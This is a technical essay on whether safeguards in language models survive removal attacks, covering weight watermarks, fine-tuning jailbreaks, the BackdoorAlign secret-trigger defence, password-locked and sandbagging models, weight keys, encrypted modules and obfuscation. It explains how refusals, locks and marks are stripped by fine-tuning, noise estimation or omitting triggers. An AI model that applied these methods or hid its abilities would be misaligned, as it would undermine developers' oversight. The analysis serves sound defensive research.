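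The comparison with language models is loose, though. The attacker in the proof recovers the whole function, while a distilled model only approximates its teacher and usually does worse on hard tasks. In the proof, "efficient" means only that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, so the algorithm could still take more computing than training the model from scratch. In that case it wouldn't count as removal in the sense used here. No one could prove that all neural networks are learnable, either, because a network can compute a pseudorandom function. The barrier therefore rules out a general proof that marks on rare inputs are unremovable, but experiments are needed to measure how much computing it would take to distil a particular model.

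The barrier does not apply to a mark that shows up in ordinary output, because step 2 fails. Some watermarks make a model favour certain words whenever it writes, and a student model trained to imitate it picks up the same preference. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) tested students trained this way, a method others had proposed, using Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters. A detector recognised about 99% of the news-style texts the students wrote, while wrongly flagging 1% of unmarked texts.

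### Noise in the last layer

*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem about marks of this second kind. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its last layer scores each token in the vocabulary, and a higher score makes the token more likely. The score can include a bias, a fixed number added for that token in every context.

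Write w* for the list of all n biases in the original model, where n is the size of the vocabulary. The owner draws a list of random numbers Δ from N(0, ε²I) and publishes the model with biases

w = w* + Δ.

The list Δ is the detection key. When ε is 0.5, a token whose bias rises by one standard deviation becomes about 1.65 times as likely relative to the others. To check a suspect model with biases z, the owner computes the score

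(z − w*) · Δ,

which is large if z still contains the added noise and close to zero if someone produced z independently.

The owner can also detect the mark from text alone by adding up the entries of Δ for the distinct tokens that appear. The sum is zero on average in unmarked text, but in marked text each distinct token adds about ε² on average if the model had many plausible choices at each step. With ε = 0.5 and 100 distinct tokens, the sum would be about 25, compared with a random spread of about 5. The gap is smaller in real text because the model often has little choice of token, as after "the United States of".

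The theorem assumes that the attacker has no better guess at the original biases than the published ones. Formally, after seeing w, the attacker regards w* as normally distributed around w with variance ε² in every direction. Suppose the attacker changes the biases by u, so that z = w + u. The owner's score becomes

(Δ + u) · Δ = |Δ|² + u · Δ.

The first term is close to ε²n. The attacker has to cancel it with the second term, u · Δ, but doesn't know which direction Δ points. To the attacker, u · Δ is therefore normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation ε|u|. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and ε = 0.5, the first term is about 12,500. If the attacker makes a change of the same length as the owner's, about 112, the second term has a standard deviation of about 56. To halve the score, the second term would have to fall about 112 standard deviations below its mean.

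The attacker therefore has to move the biases much further than the owner did. Christ and colleagues prove that removing the mark requires a distance of order εn/√(log n) from the original biases, while adding it takes only about ε√n. For the same vocabulary, and ignoring constants, the attacker's change is roughly 60 times as large. A typical token's bias would change by about 30, which multiplies or divides its odds by around ten trillion, and no model could write sensibly after that.

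The theorem measures quality by the distance between two lists of biases, which is only a proxy for how well the model writes, so it doesn't quite prove that removing the mark reduces capability. For example, adding 1,000 to every bias moves the list far but changes no probability, since only the differences between tokens matter. The detector that reads the weights would then fail to find the mark. The owner could fix this by subtracting the average bias before comparing, and the text would still carry the mark even without that fix.

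The theorem about text is narrower still. It assumes enough different tokens and enough freedom of choice in the text, and it covers attackers who change only the last layer's biases. Christ and colleagues argue informally that other changes wouldn't help attackers much, but they leave the proof to future work. The theorem doesn't cover fine-tuning, which usually changes the weights in many layers.

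They tested the mark on two OPT models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, which wrote stories, essays and code of up to 300 tokens. Another language model scored the quality, giving unmarked text an average of about 60 out of 100. On the smaller model, the detector caught at least 80% of responses once ε reached 0.5. They then attacked the larger model by adding further random noise to its biases:

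- With extra noise as large as the owner's, detection stayed above 80% for ε of 0.6 or more.
- With twice as much, the quality score fell to zero at ε = 1, and the detector still caught at least half of the responses.
- With five times as much, quality was close to zero from ε = 0.6 upwards. Detection failed largely because the text had become so repetitive that most responses had fewer than 20 different tokens.

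An attacker who defeats the mark this way has a useless model. The link between removal and lost quality therefore appears in practice, although Christ and colleagues admit it is weaker than the theory suggests at realistic text lengths. With ε = 0.3, their guarantee means little for texts with fewer than about 125 different tokens, and most of the responses had fewer than 100.

### What the attacker can find out

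The theorem assumes an attacker who knows nothing and therefore adds random noise. An attacker who knew w* could restore the original biases, a change of length 112 that would slightly improve the model. The theorem's guarantee therefore depends on the attacker's ignorance, and an attacker has several ways to learn more.

An attacker can sometimes tell from a model's architecture what to remove. *OpenMarkX* (2025), which presents a platform for watermarking open models, notes that many of these models have no bias in the output layer. Their original biases are in effect all zero, so an attacker who finds small random numbers there can delete them.

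An attacker could also learn about the owner's noise from ordinary text. When someone trains a model on a text, the gradient for a token's bias is the number of times the token appears minus its expected count under the model. If the noise has raised a bias, the expected count is too high, and training lowers the bias. In a million tokens of text, a token of average frequency in a 50,000-token vocabulary appears about 20 times, which is enough to estimate the right bias to within about 0.22. That is less than half of the noise at ε = 0.5. Rarer tokens would need more text, but they also contribute less to the mark in the model's output. Training moves the biases towards the word frequencies of the chosen text, which may differ from those of the original model, so it wouldn't restore w* perfectly. Still, this suggests that an attacker could learn most of Δ with little effort. Christ and colleagues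 didn't test such an attack. Bakshi and colleagues also regard the fixed token preferences as a weakness, and cite earlier work that reverse-engineered similar marks.

An attacker can also remove marks by combining the predictions of several models. *Linear Ensembles Wash Away Watermarks* (2026) does this with models that developers marked independently, so the noise in one is unrelated to the noise in another. Averaging five models' predictions equally reduces each owner's mark to a fifth of its original strength. But the attacker has to run all five models, and someone who already has four others of similar quality gains little from removing the mark on the fifth.

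Any such theorem has to assume that the attacker's knowledge is limited. Christ and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows enough about good text can train an unmarked model, and they cite a proof that a strong enough attacker can remove any watermark from a language model. *GaussMark* (2025), which adds noise to a chosen set of weights instead of the biases, concedes the same point. A theorem is still useful if its guarantee fails only against people who can train their own model, but if it fails against anyone with a million tokens of text, it rules out almost no attackers.

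### Newer marks and tougher tests

Bakshi and colleagues proposed a replacement that is harder to reverse-engineer. It changes the whole matrix that turns the model's internal state into token scores, so that the favoured tokens vary with the context. The added weights blend several prepared lists of favoured tokens according to the meaning of the passage. A paraphrase has a similar meaning, so it tends to produce a similar blend.

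The table compares four watermarks on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. It gives the percentage of watermarked texts that each method's detector caught at a false-positive rate of 1%. "Imitation" is the student model trained on watermarked text. Instruction tuning used the Alpaca dataset.

| Mark | News text, as released | News text, after 4-bit quantization | News text, after instruction tuning | Instruction answers, after instruction tuning | Paraphrased text |
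|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christ and colleagues | 99.4 | 99.4 | 96.5 | 70.7 | 72.4 |
| Bakshi and colleagues | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 69.9 | 90.7 |
| *GaussMark* | 84.6 | 85.4 | 77.5 | 30.1 | 55.0 |
| Imitation | 98.6 | 97.6 | 95.2 | 9.0 | 60.2 |

The mark of Christ and colleagues did better here than its theorem guarantees, since the proof covers neither instruction tuning nor paraphrasing. However, these numbers depend on the strength of each mark. When Bakshi and colleagues set the marks to give text of about the same quality, they detected 99.9% of texts with their own mark and about 87% with Christ and colleagues' mark.

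They also fine-tuned the models on about 60 million tokens of web text to erase the marks. All four marks became harder to detect as training went on, though the new one lasted best. Llama 2 was trained on about 2 trillion tokens, so this attack used about 0.003% as much text. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) tested earlier methods against quantization, pruning, merging and fine-tuning, and according to Bakshi and colleagues, none stayed detectable through all of them. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) has since reported a mark that survived every merging method it tested and did not reduce the model's performance before the merge.

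Bakshi and colleagues offer more evidence that removal takes a lot of compute. They erased the model's final matrix and retrained it from scratch on 800 million tokens. Perplexity was still 352, compared with 15.1 for the marked model. But this attack is needlessly destructive, since the marked matrix is a far better starting point than a random one. 800 million tokens is also a tiny amount of training for a modern model, so the result doesn't show that removal takes anything close to the compute used to build the model.

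The new mark also works only if the owner keeps the original matrix private, because anyone who has it can subtract it from the published one and recover the mark. The method therefore can't be used on a model whose original weights are already public.

### The owner's cost and the remover's cost

The second step of the entanglement argument is that anyone who damages a resistant safeguard also damages the model's abilities. The third step is that the safeguard therefore makes the model less capable even if nobody tampers with it, so the owner loses capability too. None of these theorems supports that inference, and the marked pseudorandom functions of Cohen and colleagues contradict it. Nobody can remove the mark and keep a working program, so the mark is fully entangled, yet the marked program gives wrong answers on only a negligible fraction of inputs. The owner does have to supply the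 extra computation that obfuscation requires.

Watermarks for language models show a similar gap. Bakshi and colleagues found no statistically significant loss of accuracy on three standard benchmarks, while the random-noise attack on Christ's watermark had to ruin the text before detection fell to half. A watermark can therefore leave a model's capability nearly intact even when trying to remove it blindly ruins the model's output.

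However, the two marks are hard to remove for different reasons. With the pseudorandom functions, knowing the method and being able to test for the mark at will don't help an attacker remove it. The mark in the biases can be removed cleanly by subtracting Δ, so it is secure only as long as the attacker doesn't know Δ. The random-noise attack does damage because it searches in the wrong directions, and the same noise would damage an unmarked model just as much. Anything that points the attacker in the right direction lets them remove the mark without that damage. For a refusal, training on the refused requests provides that direction.

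## Can a hidden trigger be turned into a safety behaviour?

A backdoor and a refusal both act on one set of inputs and leave everything else alone. But a developer who took a fingerprint that survives fine-tuning and replaced its output, "hedgehog", with "I can't help with that" would not necessarily get a refusal that survives too, because the two mechanisms differ in at least five ways that matter for removal.

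| Question | Hidden trigger | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows the affected inputs? | Only the holder of the backdoor key | Anyone who wants the forbidden help |
| How many are there? | A few planted prompts, or a negligible fraction of all inputs | An open-ended set that includes every rewording |
| What must the output be? | A fixed answer, or one written into the input | The result of a judgement about the request |
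| Can the attacker check that removal worked? | Usually not without the key | Yes, by asking |
| Does later training contradict it? | Almost never | Whenever the attacker chooses the data, and sometimes by accident |

The most important factor is whether an attacker knows an input that activates the safeguard. A developer can't stop attackers from finding one by keeping the list of forbidden requests secret, because any request that makes the safeguard act is such an input. The safeguard gives no protection against requests that don't activate it.

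To remove a behaviour by fine-tuning, an attacker needs an input that activates it, but doesn't need to find the weights responsible. The probabilities that a model gives to all possible replies to a prompt add up to 1. If a model refuses a request 99% of the time, and training raises the probability of a compliant reply to 60%, the probability of refusal falls to at most 40%. The attacker can't target a backdoor with this training without knowing its trigger.

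A refusal affects many inputs, so randomly varying the prompt doesn't get around it, although this does get around many backdoors. But having so many affected inputs also gives the attacker an endless supply of examples to train on.

A refusal can't simply copy the signature check, because the check is a fixed calculation and a refusal requires judgement. Deciding whether a question about viruses comes from a vaccine developer or a poisoner takes much of the model's understanding of language, so recognising a harmful request is already entangled with the model's abilities. Abliteration works because the step from recognising the request to declining it is not entangled in this way.

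Being able to check whether a removal attempt worked helps an attacker, but it isn't always decisive. The marked pseudorandom functions of Cohen and colleagues stay marked even though anyone can test for the mark, but there the attacker has no source for the correct answers that the mark replaced. A model that refuses, however, can usually still give the forbidden answer, and training only has to bring it out.

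*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) notes that models can lose their safety training when they are trained further, even on benign data.

If the forbidden requests can't be the secret, the defender has to keep something else secret. Researchers have tried using either a secret key that switches on safe behaviour or one that unlocks the model's abilities.

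### A secret that switches safety on

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, built a backdoor that triggers safe behaviour. They designed it for companies that let customers fine-tune a hosted model by uploading examples. Earlier work they cite had broken a GPT model's safety training this way with ten examples, for less than $0.20.

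Their method, BackdoorAlign, works as follows:

1. The provider generates a string of 150 random tokens and keeps it secret.
2. The provider adds 11 safety examples to the customer's data. Each pairs a harmful question with a safe answer and has the secret string at the front of its system prompt.
3. The provider trains the model on everything together. The customer's examples don't contain the string, so the model learns to behave safely when the string is there, whatever else it learns.
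4. From then on, the provider puts the string in front of every conversation, where customers can't see it.

Wang and colleagues tested this against customers who uploaded 100 harmful examples. They had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5, and they also counted the harmful questions that the model didn't refuse.

| Model | Measure | Before the attack | No defence | 11 safety examples without the string | BackdoorAlign |
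|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmfulness | 1.11 | 4.68 | 2.49 | 1.22 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Not refused | 3.27% | 94.91% | 34.91% | 3.64% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Harmfulness | 1.25 | 4.86 | 4.55 | 1.73 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Not refused | 5.45% | 75.64% | 60.00% | 14.91% |

The same 11 examples barely helped GPT-3.5 without the string. The customer's harmful examples directly contradict them and outnumber them nine to one. With the string, nothing in the customer's data contradicts them, and fingerprints are protected in the same way.

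The defence had little effect on capability. Llama scored 51.19% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, before the attack and 51.88% with the defence. GPT-3.5 fell from 82.49% to 69.17% with the defence and to 69.77% without it, so the harmful training caused nearly all of the loss.

The method also worked when the harmful examples were mixed with 1,000 legitimate ones. When a customer was training a model to summarise dialogues, the method cut the share of harmful questions the model did not refuse from 72.00% to 10.55%. When the task was writing database queries, the share fell from 55.64% to 6.91%. Performance on the customer's task dropped slightly in both cases, from 0.48 to 0.46 for summaries and from 0.95 to 0.91 for queries.

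Wang and colleagues also tested the defended Llama model without the secret string, and the share of harmful questions it did not refuse rose from 3.64% to 26.18%. If the weights were open, anyone running the model on their own machine could leave the string out too. They could also fine-tune it without the 11 safety examples, which would bring the share back to the undefended 94.91%. Wang and colleagues claim protection only for hosted models, where the provider controls both the training and the prompt.

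A developer might try to build the string into the model, for example as fixed numbers that the network always places before the user's text. But the string would then be in the published file, where the attacker could delete it, or keep it and train the model to comply even when it is present. Aaronson's hidden shutdown phrase has a related weakness, because someone has to send the phrase to the model, and whoever runs the model controls its inputs.

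### A secret that unlocks ability

Alternatively, the model can behave safely by default and regain the ability only when given the secret. An attacker then gains nothing by leaving the secret out. Signature-based authentication was an attempt to do this for image classifiers, and password-locked models do it for language models.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to do their best when a password appeared in the prompt and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For example, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote good code when given the password, but otherwise wrote code like that of Pythia-1B, which has a seventh as many parameters. They did this to find out whether a safety tester could bring out an ability that a model was hiding, not to build a safeguard, but an attacker faces the same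 problem.

On tasks with long answers, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations weren't much better than four. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because the model learns less from a one-letter answer than from a page of code.

When Greenblatt and colleagues locked each subject with its own password, training on one locked subject often restored performance on the others, but training on a subject they had never locked did little.

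Fine-tuning tends to make shallow changes, so a lock trained in from the start might go deeper. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with toy models of 18 million parameters that learned to apply short chains of simple functions. Locks trained from scratch took two to four times as much data to remove, but a small number of demonstrations was still enough to remove all of them.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, repeated the exercise on a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. (Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test.) One team prepared five models, two with password locks and three without. A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which were locked, using transcripts, prompts and measurements of the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five correctly. After another 80 hours, during which it could also train the models, it classified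 two correctly.

Yet training on a single correct demonstration of the locked task fully restored the ability in every locked model. The second team failed at detection because the same training sometimes improved unlocked models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been locked. An attacker who wants the ability doesn't need to know whether the model was locked.

Whether training removed the locks depended on what the data contained. Demonstrations of tasks the models hadn't been hiding didn't remove them, and neither did training the models to stop refusing. This fits Greenblatt and colleagues' result with unlocked subjects. Someone who wants help with a weapon knows which tasks to try, but an auditor may not.

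Taylor and colleagues warn that password locks may be easier to undo than other kinds of hidden ability, which gives developers a reason to doubt that a password lock would work as a safeguard. Both of their locked models came from the same base model.

### Knowing the question but not the answer

All the quick unlocking described above relied on good demonstrations, which an attacker may not have. Someone who wants a weapon design knows what to ask but may have no correct answer to train the model on.

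When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked model on demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, it ended up better than Llama 7B but often well short of its own hidden level, however many demonstrations they used. They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, only a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. It recovered most of the ability to write and criticise code. It did much worse on maths when the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, because the model almost never produced a right answer for the training to reward.

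So a lock might hold longest for abilities that are rare, hard to demonstrate and hard to check. Some of the most dangerous abilities fit that description, since testing a weapon design may require a laboratory. But it isn't safe to rely on this, because unlocking spreads between subjects, and an attacker might train on an easier locked question whose answer is in a textbook. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning* also cites evidence that training on a safeguarded model's harmless outputs can bring out harmful abilities in another model. These difficulties don't protect ordinary refusals, which OpenAI removed from gpt-oss by rewarding the model simply for complying.

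### Stronger locks

One way to reinforce a password lock is circuit-breaking, which trains the model to scramble its internal representations whenever the password is missing. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tested it on four separately trained copies of a locked model. Fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the hidden performance. Editing the model's internal activity recovered 99% on a plain lock but left the reinforced model slightly worse than before, apparently because the scrambling happens again on every run, so later layers undo a repair made in earlier ones.

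This is the best result so far for a learned lock, and it is evidence against the view that fine-tuning always breaks such locks. But it rests on only four copies, and it didn't fully carry over to another circuit-broken model, which Hofstätter and colleagues had released earlier. The same edit restored 97% of that model's hidden performance on a simple scoring of answers, although its text was much less coherent than with the password (0.45 on a scale where the unlocked model scores about 1).

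The reinforcement may also reduce capability. He, Duddu and Asokan (*Locket*, 2025) judge that the circuit-broken lock from Hofstätter and colleagues does not preserve the model's other abilities. They were promoting a rival method, which may have biased their judgement, but Casper and colleagues describe the same trade-off in other defences.

Their own method is for companies that sell features separately, such as maths or coding. The provider trains a small add-on for each feature that makes the model refuse to use it, and attaches the add-ons for whatever a customer hasn't paid for. He and colleagues report that the model refused every request for a locked feature, lost less than 7% of its performance on the others, and gave in to fewer than 5% of adversarial prompts. With open weights, an attacker could leave the add-ons off. They don't claim the method would prevent this, and they cite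 earlier work in which people with the weights reactivated locked features by fine-tuning. They also note that an attacker can extract a password from a model's weights and share it.

*Identity Lock* (2025) trains a model to refuse everything unless the prompt contains a wake word. A GPT-4o mini model with this lock refused 99% of questions without the word, and the lock slightly reduced accuracy in most of the paper's tests. These figures only measure how well the lock stops people who don't have the word. A model that refuses everything is easy to target with fine-tuning, because training it on any question paired with a good answer works against the lock.

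### Keys made of weights

Passwords in the prompt share a weakness because the model has to recognise them. The weights already contain everything needed to use the ability, and the password only activates it, which an attacker can also do by training the model. Some newer schemes instead leave something the ability needs out of the published file.

In *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025), the key is a list of positions in the model and the correct weight for each. The developer picks a small set of weights that strongly affect the model's behaviour and changes them so much that the published model is useless. An authorised user writes the correct values back. The published model doesn't contain those values, but an attacker only needs values that work about as well, which gradient descent is designed to find. The attacker could also look for weights with suspiciously extreme values and start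 there.

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes tiered language models, which run normally as published but gain extra abilities when a key is used to rearrange their weights. The key lists pairs of attention heads and pairs of neurons to swap between layers, involving about 5% of the parameters.

This method can't be added to a finished model, because swapping the model's weights around would break it. El Feghali and colleagues therefore train both arrangements together from the start. The movable weights learn only from the rearranged model, so the public model learns to rely on the remaining weights. Private training then changes only the movable weights and penalises any change in the public model's behaviour.

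They trained models with 180 and 650 million parameters this way. With the key, the larger model learned Spanish and, separately, learned to follow instructions, winning over 85% of comparisons on a standard test where the public version won about 15%. Running the rearranged model on every twentieth training step added about 5% to the computation, and the smaller model needed about 6% more steps than an ordinary model to reach the same quality on public text. Both increases are modest, and the public model can still be trained freely.

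To test the lock, they taught the keyed version of the smaller model 400 invented biographies. An attacker without the key then trained the public version on half of them. After 100 passes over that half, the model couldn't recall any biography from the other half and did no better than a model that had never seen any of them. By contrast, a single demonstration often restores most of what a password lock hides.

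The test is less reassuring for abilities than for facts. One invented person's salary can't be inferred from another's, so only a leak could have helped the attacker. But abilities generalise from examples, so someone else could teach the model an ability again even if the lock leaked nothing. The keyed model learned to follow instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset, and anyone could presumably train the public version on the same data.

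The key for the larger model is 12.71 kibibytes, or about 104,000 bits, which is too long to find by trying every possibility. But a large number of possible keys doesn't make a scheme secure. The substitution ciphers in newspaper puzzles have about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, and people still solve them by hand because a partly correct guess produces partly readable words. The scheme passes a basic test for this weakness. When given random subsets of the key, the model produced almost no correct answers until the subsets included more than 90% of it.

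However, accuracy is a coarse measure, and an attacker could instead watch the probability that the model assigns to the right answer, which might start to rise much earlier than accuracy does. The attacker can also narrow the search, because private training detectably affects the size of the movable weights, and a simple detector based on size identified them moderately well. El Feghali and colleagues say that they haven't tested structured searches for the swaps and have no cryptographic proof.

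### Encrypting the ability itself

Attackers of learned locks rely on partial progress, which encryption prevents. A standard cipher turns a file of weights into bits that look random to anyone without the key. Decrypting with a key that has one wrong bit produces noise, as does using a key with half its bits wrong, so an attacker can't tell whether a guess was close. The attacker can't fine-tune the encrypted weights either, because there is no functioning network to train.

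*CryptoTensors* (2025) describes a file format of this kind for language models. The format is meant to make recovering or using the model infeasible for an attacker who has the whole file and any available tools but not the keys. Ordinary software decrypts the model before it runs, so the attacks on ciphers built out of ReLUs don't apply. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a proposal for governing open-weight models, calls parameter-level encryption promising but early-stage and technically demanding.

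A fully encrypted model isn't open. To use encryption as a safeguard on an open-weight model, the developer has to encrypt only the weights that hold the dangerous ability, which requires those weights to be separate from the rest.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRAM, a method that adds several small modules to each layer of a language model and assigns each module one subject. When training text is about virology, the virology module always learns from it, while the shared part of the model learns from it only some of the time. Ordinary text trains the shared part. Deleting the virology module after training removes most of what the model learned about virology.

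They tested this on an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The model did nearly as well on general text as one trained in the usual way. They then deleted modules and tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on about half a million tokens. The stripped model resisted this about as well as a model whose training data had been filtered to exclude the subject, and much better than one trained on the subject and then put through an unlearning procedure. The similarity to data filtering held in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

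Roland and colleagues suggest that developers could delete the dangerous modules before publishing a model. A developer could instead encrypt the modules, publish them with the rest of the model, and give keys to approved laboratories. Everyone else would have the encrypted files but could not read them. Each module in the 800-million-parameter model has 49.2 million parameters, which take up about 98 megabytes at 16 bits per parameter.

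Two conditions have to hold. The first is that the ability is only in the module. *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026) puts restricted abilities into separate parts of a hosted model. It distinguishes guaranteeing that a private module didn't run, which software can do, from showing that the rest of the model lacks the ability, which takes experiments.

The experiments so far show partial separation. In one, Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training text by subject. After they deleted the modules, the model still predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does 60% of the way through its training. With data filtering, the figure was 85%, because unlabelled virology papers slipped through the filter. Some of the remaining skill is general knowledge of English, so 60% doesn't mean that the model kept 60% of its virology knowledge. But an attacker would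 still start from that level rather than from zero. Roland and colleagues accept that when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible for any method to separate them cleanly. They also don't know whether the separation survives later stages of training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions.

The second condition is that nobody with a key leaks the module. A laboratory has to decrypt the module to use it, which puts the unencrypted weights on its computers. If a single copy were posted online, the module would be public permanently, and changing the keys wouldn't help. *CryptoTensors* doesn't cover how keys are distributed and assumes that a trustworthy service stores them. A developer could mark each laboratory's copy differently to trace leaks, but couldn't make a leaked module secret again.

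Even if both conditions hold, encryption protects no better than deletion against someone without a key. It only adds a convenient way to serve people who have one. Every legitimate user without a key still loses the capability, including vaccine researchers who never applied for one.

A refusal is weak because an attacker can separate it from the model's abilities, so it would need to be entangled with them. An encrypted module doesn't need that entanglement if the developer can separate the dangerous ability from everything else in the model, but without that separation it is not a strong safeguard.

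A learned lock leaves the ability intact in the model file, and further training can alter the lock unless something like an obfuscated safety check could hide where it connects to the ability.

### Careless users and hosted models

Many safeguards fail even when no one attacks them. A company might fine-tune an open model on its own records and lose some of the model's refusals without noticing. In tests by Wang and colleagues, training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 harmless dialogue summaries doubled the share of harmful questions it didn't refuse, from 3.27% to 6.55%. Training on database queries raised the share to 8.73%.

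Here the comparison with backdoors is much more favourable, because nobody is choosing data to contradict the safeguard and the careless company is willing to cooperate. A developer could publish a safety prefix and a few examples, with instructions to include them in any fine-tuning. The prefix wouldn't need to be secret. When Wang and colleagues replaced the random string with readable instructions, the model failed to refuse between 7% and 8% of harmful questions, compared with 3.64% for the random string, even after training on purely harmful data.

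This would usefully prevent accidents, but not deliberate misuse. With open weights, a single attacker can remove the safeguard and post the resulting model for everyone else to download.

Hosting is the other favourable case, because a provider that keeps the weights can add a secret string, attach refusal add-ons or switch off a module, and customers can't undo any of it. The protection is still incomplete. Even with BackdoorAlign, GPT-3.5 failed to refuse 14.91% of harmful questions after the attack, nearly three times as many as before it.

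It also lasts only as long as the provider keeps control of the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no known case of confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but it warns that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers. A thief could leave out the string and the add-ons, just as someone who downloads an open model can. Encrypted modules would give more protection if the thief copied only stored files, but they wouldn't help if the thief reached a machine running the model, because the weights have to be decrypted there.

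## Could program obfuscation fuse a safety check with the model?

Unlike encrypted weights, an obfuscated program runs in its scrambled form, so nobody needs to unscramble it. In principle, a developer could scramble a model together with its safety check and publish only the result.

Write M(x) for the model's answer to a request x, and H(x) for a test that outputs 1 if the request is harmful and 0 otherwise. The developer builds a program P that works as follows:

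- if H(x) = 1, P(x) is a refusal;
- otherwise, P(x) = M(x).

The developer then publishes O(P), where O is the obfuscator. Publishing P in readable form would let anyone delete the check and recover M. *OML*, a proposal for distributing models that people run on their own machines with the model owner's permission, notes that a readable check for a valid permit could be deleted in the same way.

With an ideal obfuscator, people who download O(P) can efficiently compute nothing from it that they couldn't also compute by sending requests to P on somebody else's server. Cryptographers call such a program a virtual black box. An attacker could still reword requests in the hope that H makes a mistake, but could not fine-tune the weights or suppress an internal signal.

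### Why no obfuscator can hide everything

Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program. Their counterexample starts with two small programs that contain the same two secret random strings, a and b, each of (say) 128 bits:

- C outputs b if its input is a, and a string of zeros otherwise.
- D takes another program as its input, runs that program on a, and outputs 1 if the result is b and 0 otherwise.

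Someone who can only send inputs to C and D can't tell C from a program that always outputs zeros, because they would have to guess all 128 bits of a to get any other output from C. But someone who has the code, even scrambled, can give C to D as input. D then outputs 1, whereas it would almost certainly output 0 for the program that always outputs zeros. No obfuscator can prevent this, because the scrambled C still has to do what C does.

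The rest of the proof combines both programs into one, with an extra input bit that selects between them. Programs with fixed-length inputs require a more elaborate version of the proof, because the scrambled code of C may not fit into D's input.

The same paper describes programs whose complete source code anyone can reconstruct from any program with the same behaviour, even though querying them reveals nothing about that code. An obfuscator can't prevent this reconstruction, even if it has unlimited time or is allowed to make occasional mistakes.

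Barak and colleagues call their counterexample somewhat contrived, and it is very different from a language model that refuses requests. Their theorem rules out a method that can obfuscate every program, but leaves open whether some method works for language models. However, Goldwasser and Kalai argue in *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input* that obfuscation is unlikely to work for most programs of interest once the attacker has side information. Someone attacking a language model has plenty of side information, including textbooks and other models.

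### The best that any obfuscator can do

iO promises less. It guarantees only that the scrambled versions of two equal-sized programs with the same behaviour look alike. Goldwasser and Rothblum (2007), in *On Best-Possible Obfuscation*, note that this gives no intuitive assurance that anything stays hidden. For example, a very slow obfuscator that always printed the smallest program with the same behaviour would satisfy the definition, even if that program was easy to read.

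They proposed a more intuitive standard. An obfuscator is best-possible if whatever an efficient attacker can learn from O(P), someone could also efficiently learn from any other program Q with the same size and behaviour. They then proved that every efficient iO scheme meets this standard:

1. Suppose an attacker has a method L that extracts some information from O(P).
2. Someone who holds Q can obfuscate it and run L on O(Q).
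3. No efficient test can tell O(P) from O(Q), so L extracts the same information from O(Q), up to a negligible difference.
4. That information was therefore available from Q all along.

The obfuscator has to be efficient because the person who holds Q has to run it in step 2.

Even a best-possible obfuscator may hide nothing. Goldwasser and Rothblum give the example of a program that outputs 1 for one secret string and 0 for every other string. If the program must be written as an ordered binary decision diagram, a flowchart that reads the input bits in a fixed order and never goes back, it has a unique smallest version that a computer can find quickly. An obfuscator that outputs this smallest diagram is best-possible within this format, because every equivalent diagram can be reduced to it. But anyone can read the secret string from that diagram.

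### When the missing answers stay missing

Goldwasser and Rothblum don't discuss refusals. The following argument is an inference from their theorem, and it gives a condition under which an attacker can't get past the check in P.

1. Suppose there is a program K that has the same size as P and behaves exactly like P on every input, and that someone could have built without ever having the forbidden answers. K refuses the flagged requests because it has no answers to give.
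2. Suppose an attacker has an efficient method for extracting the forbidden answers from O(P).
3. By the theorem, the same method extracts them from O(K), which anyone who holds K can produce.
4. K never contained those answers, so the method must have worked them out from the permitted answers and from what the attacker already knew.

Removing the check is then at least as hard as learning the missing answers from a model that never contained them, even though P contains the whole of M and the attacker knows exactly which requests P refuses. The argument requires K to exist, but nobody has to build it. A developer who did have K could publish it directly instead of obfuscating P.

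How much protection this gives depends on how the missing answers relate to the permitted ones. For example, a program might compute a pseudorandom function but refuse one input, x*. In a standard construction, the function's values are the leaves of a binary tree. The secret key is the top node, and each node determines the two below it. For 128-bit inputs, the program could store the 128 nodes that branch off the path to x* instead of the key. These nodes take up about 2 kilobytes and determine every value except the one at x*, which still looks random to anyone who has them.

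A program that stores only those nodes can serve as K, so an attacker who holds the obfuscated P can't recover the missing value. The refusal doesn't reduce capability on any other input, and knowing the refused request doesn't help the attacker remove it. This contradicts the claim that only safeguards that reduce capability can resist removal, at least for this kind of program and if iO exists.

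Suppose a program multiplies whole numbers but refuses to multiply 17 by 23. An attacker can ask for 17 × 22, receive 374, and add 17 to get 391. The theorem still applies, since a K that never held 391 could exist, but it does not protect that answer because the attacker can compute it from permitted ones.

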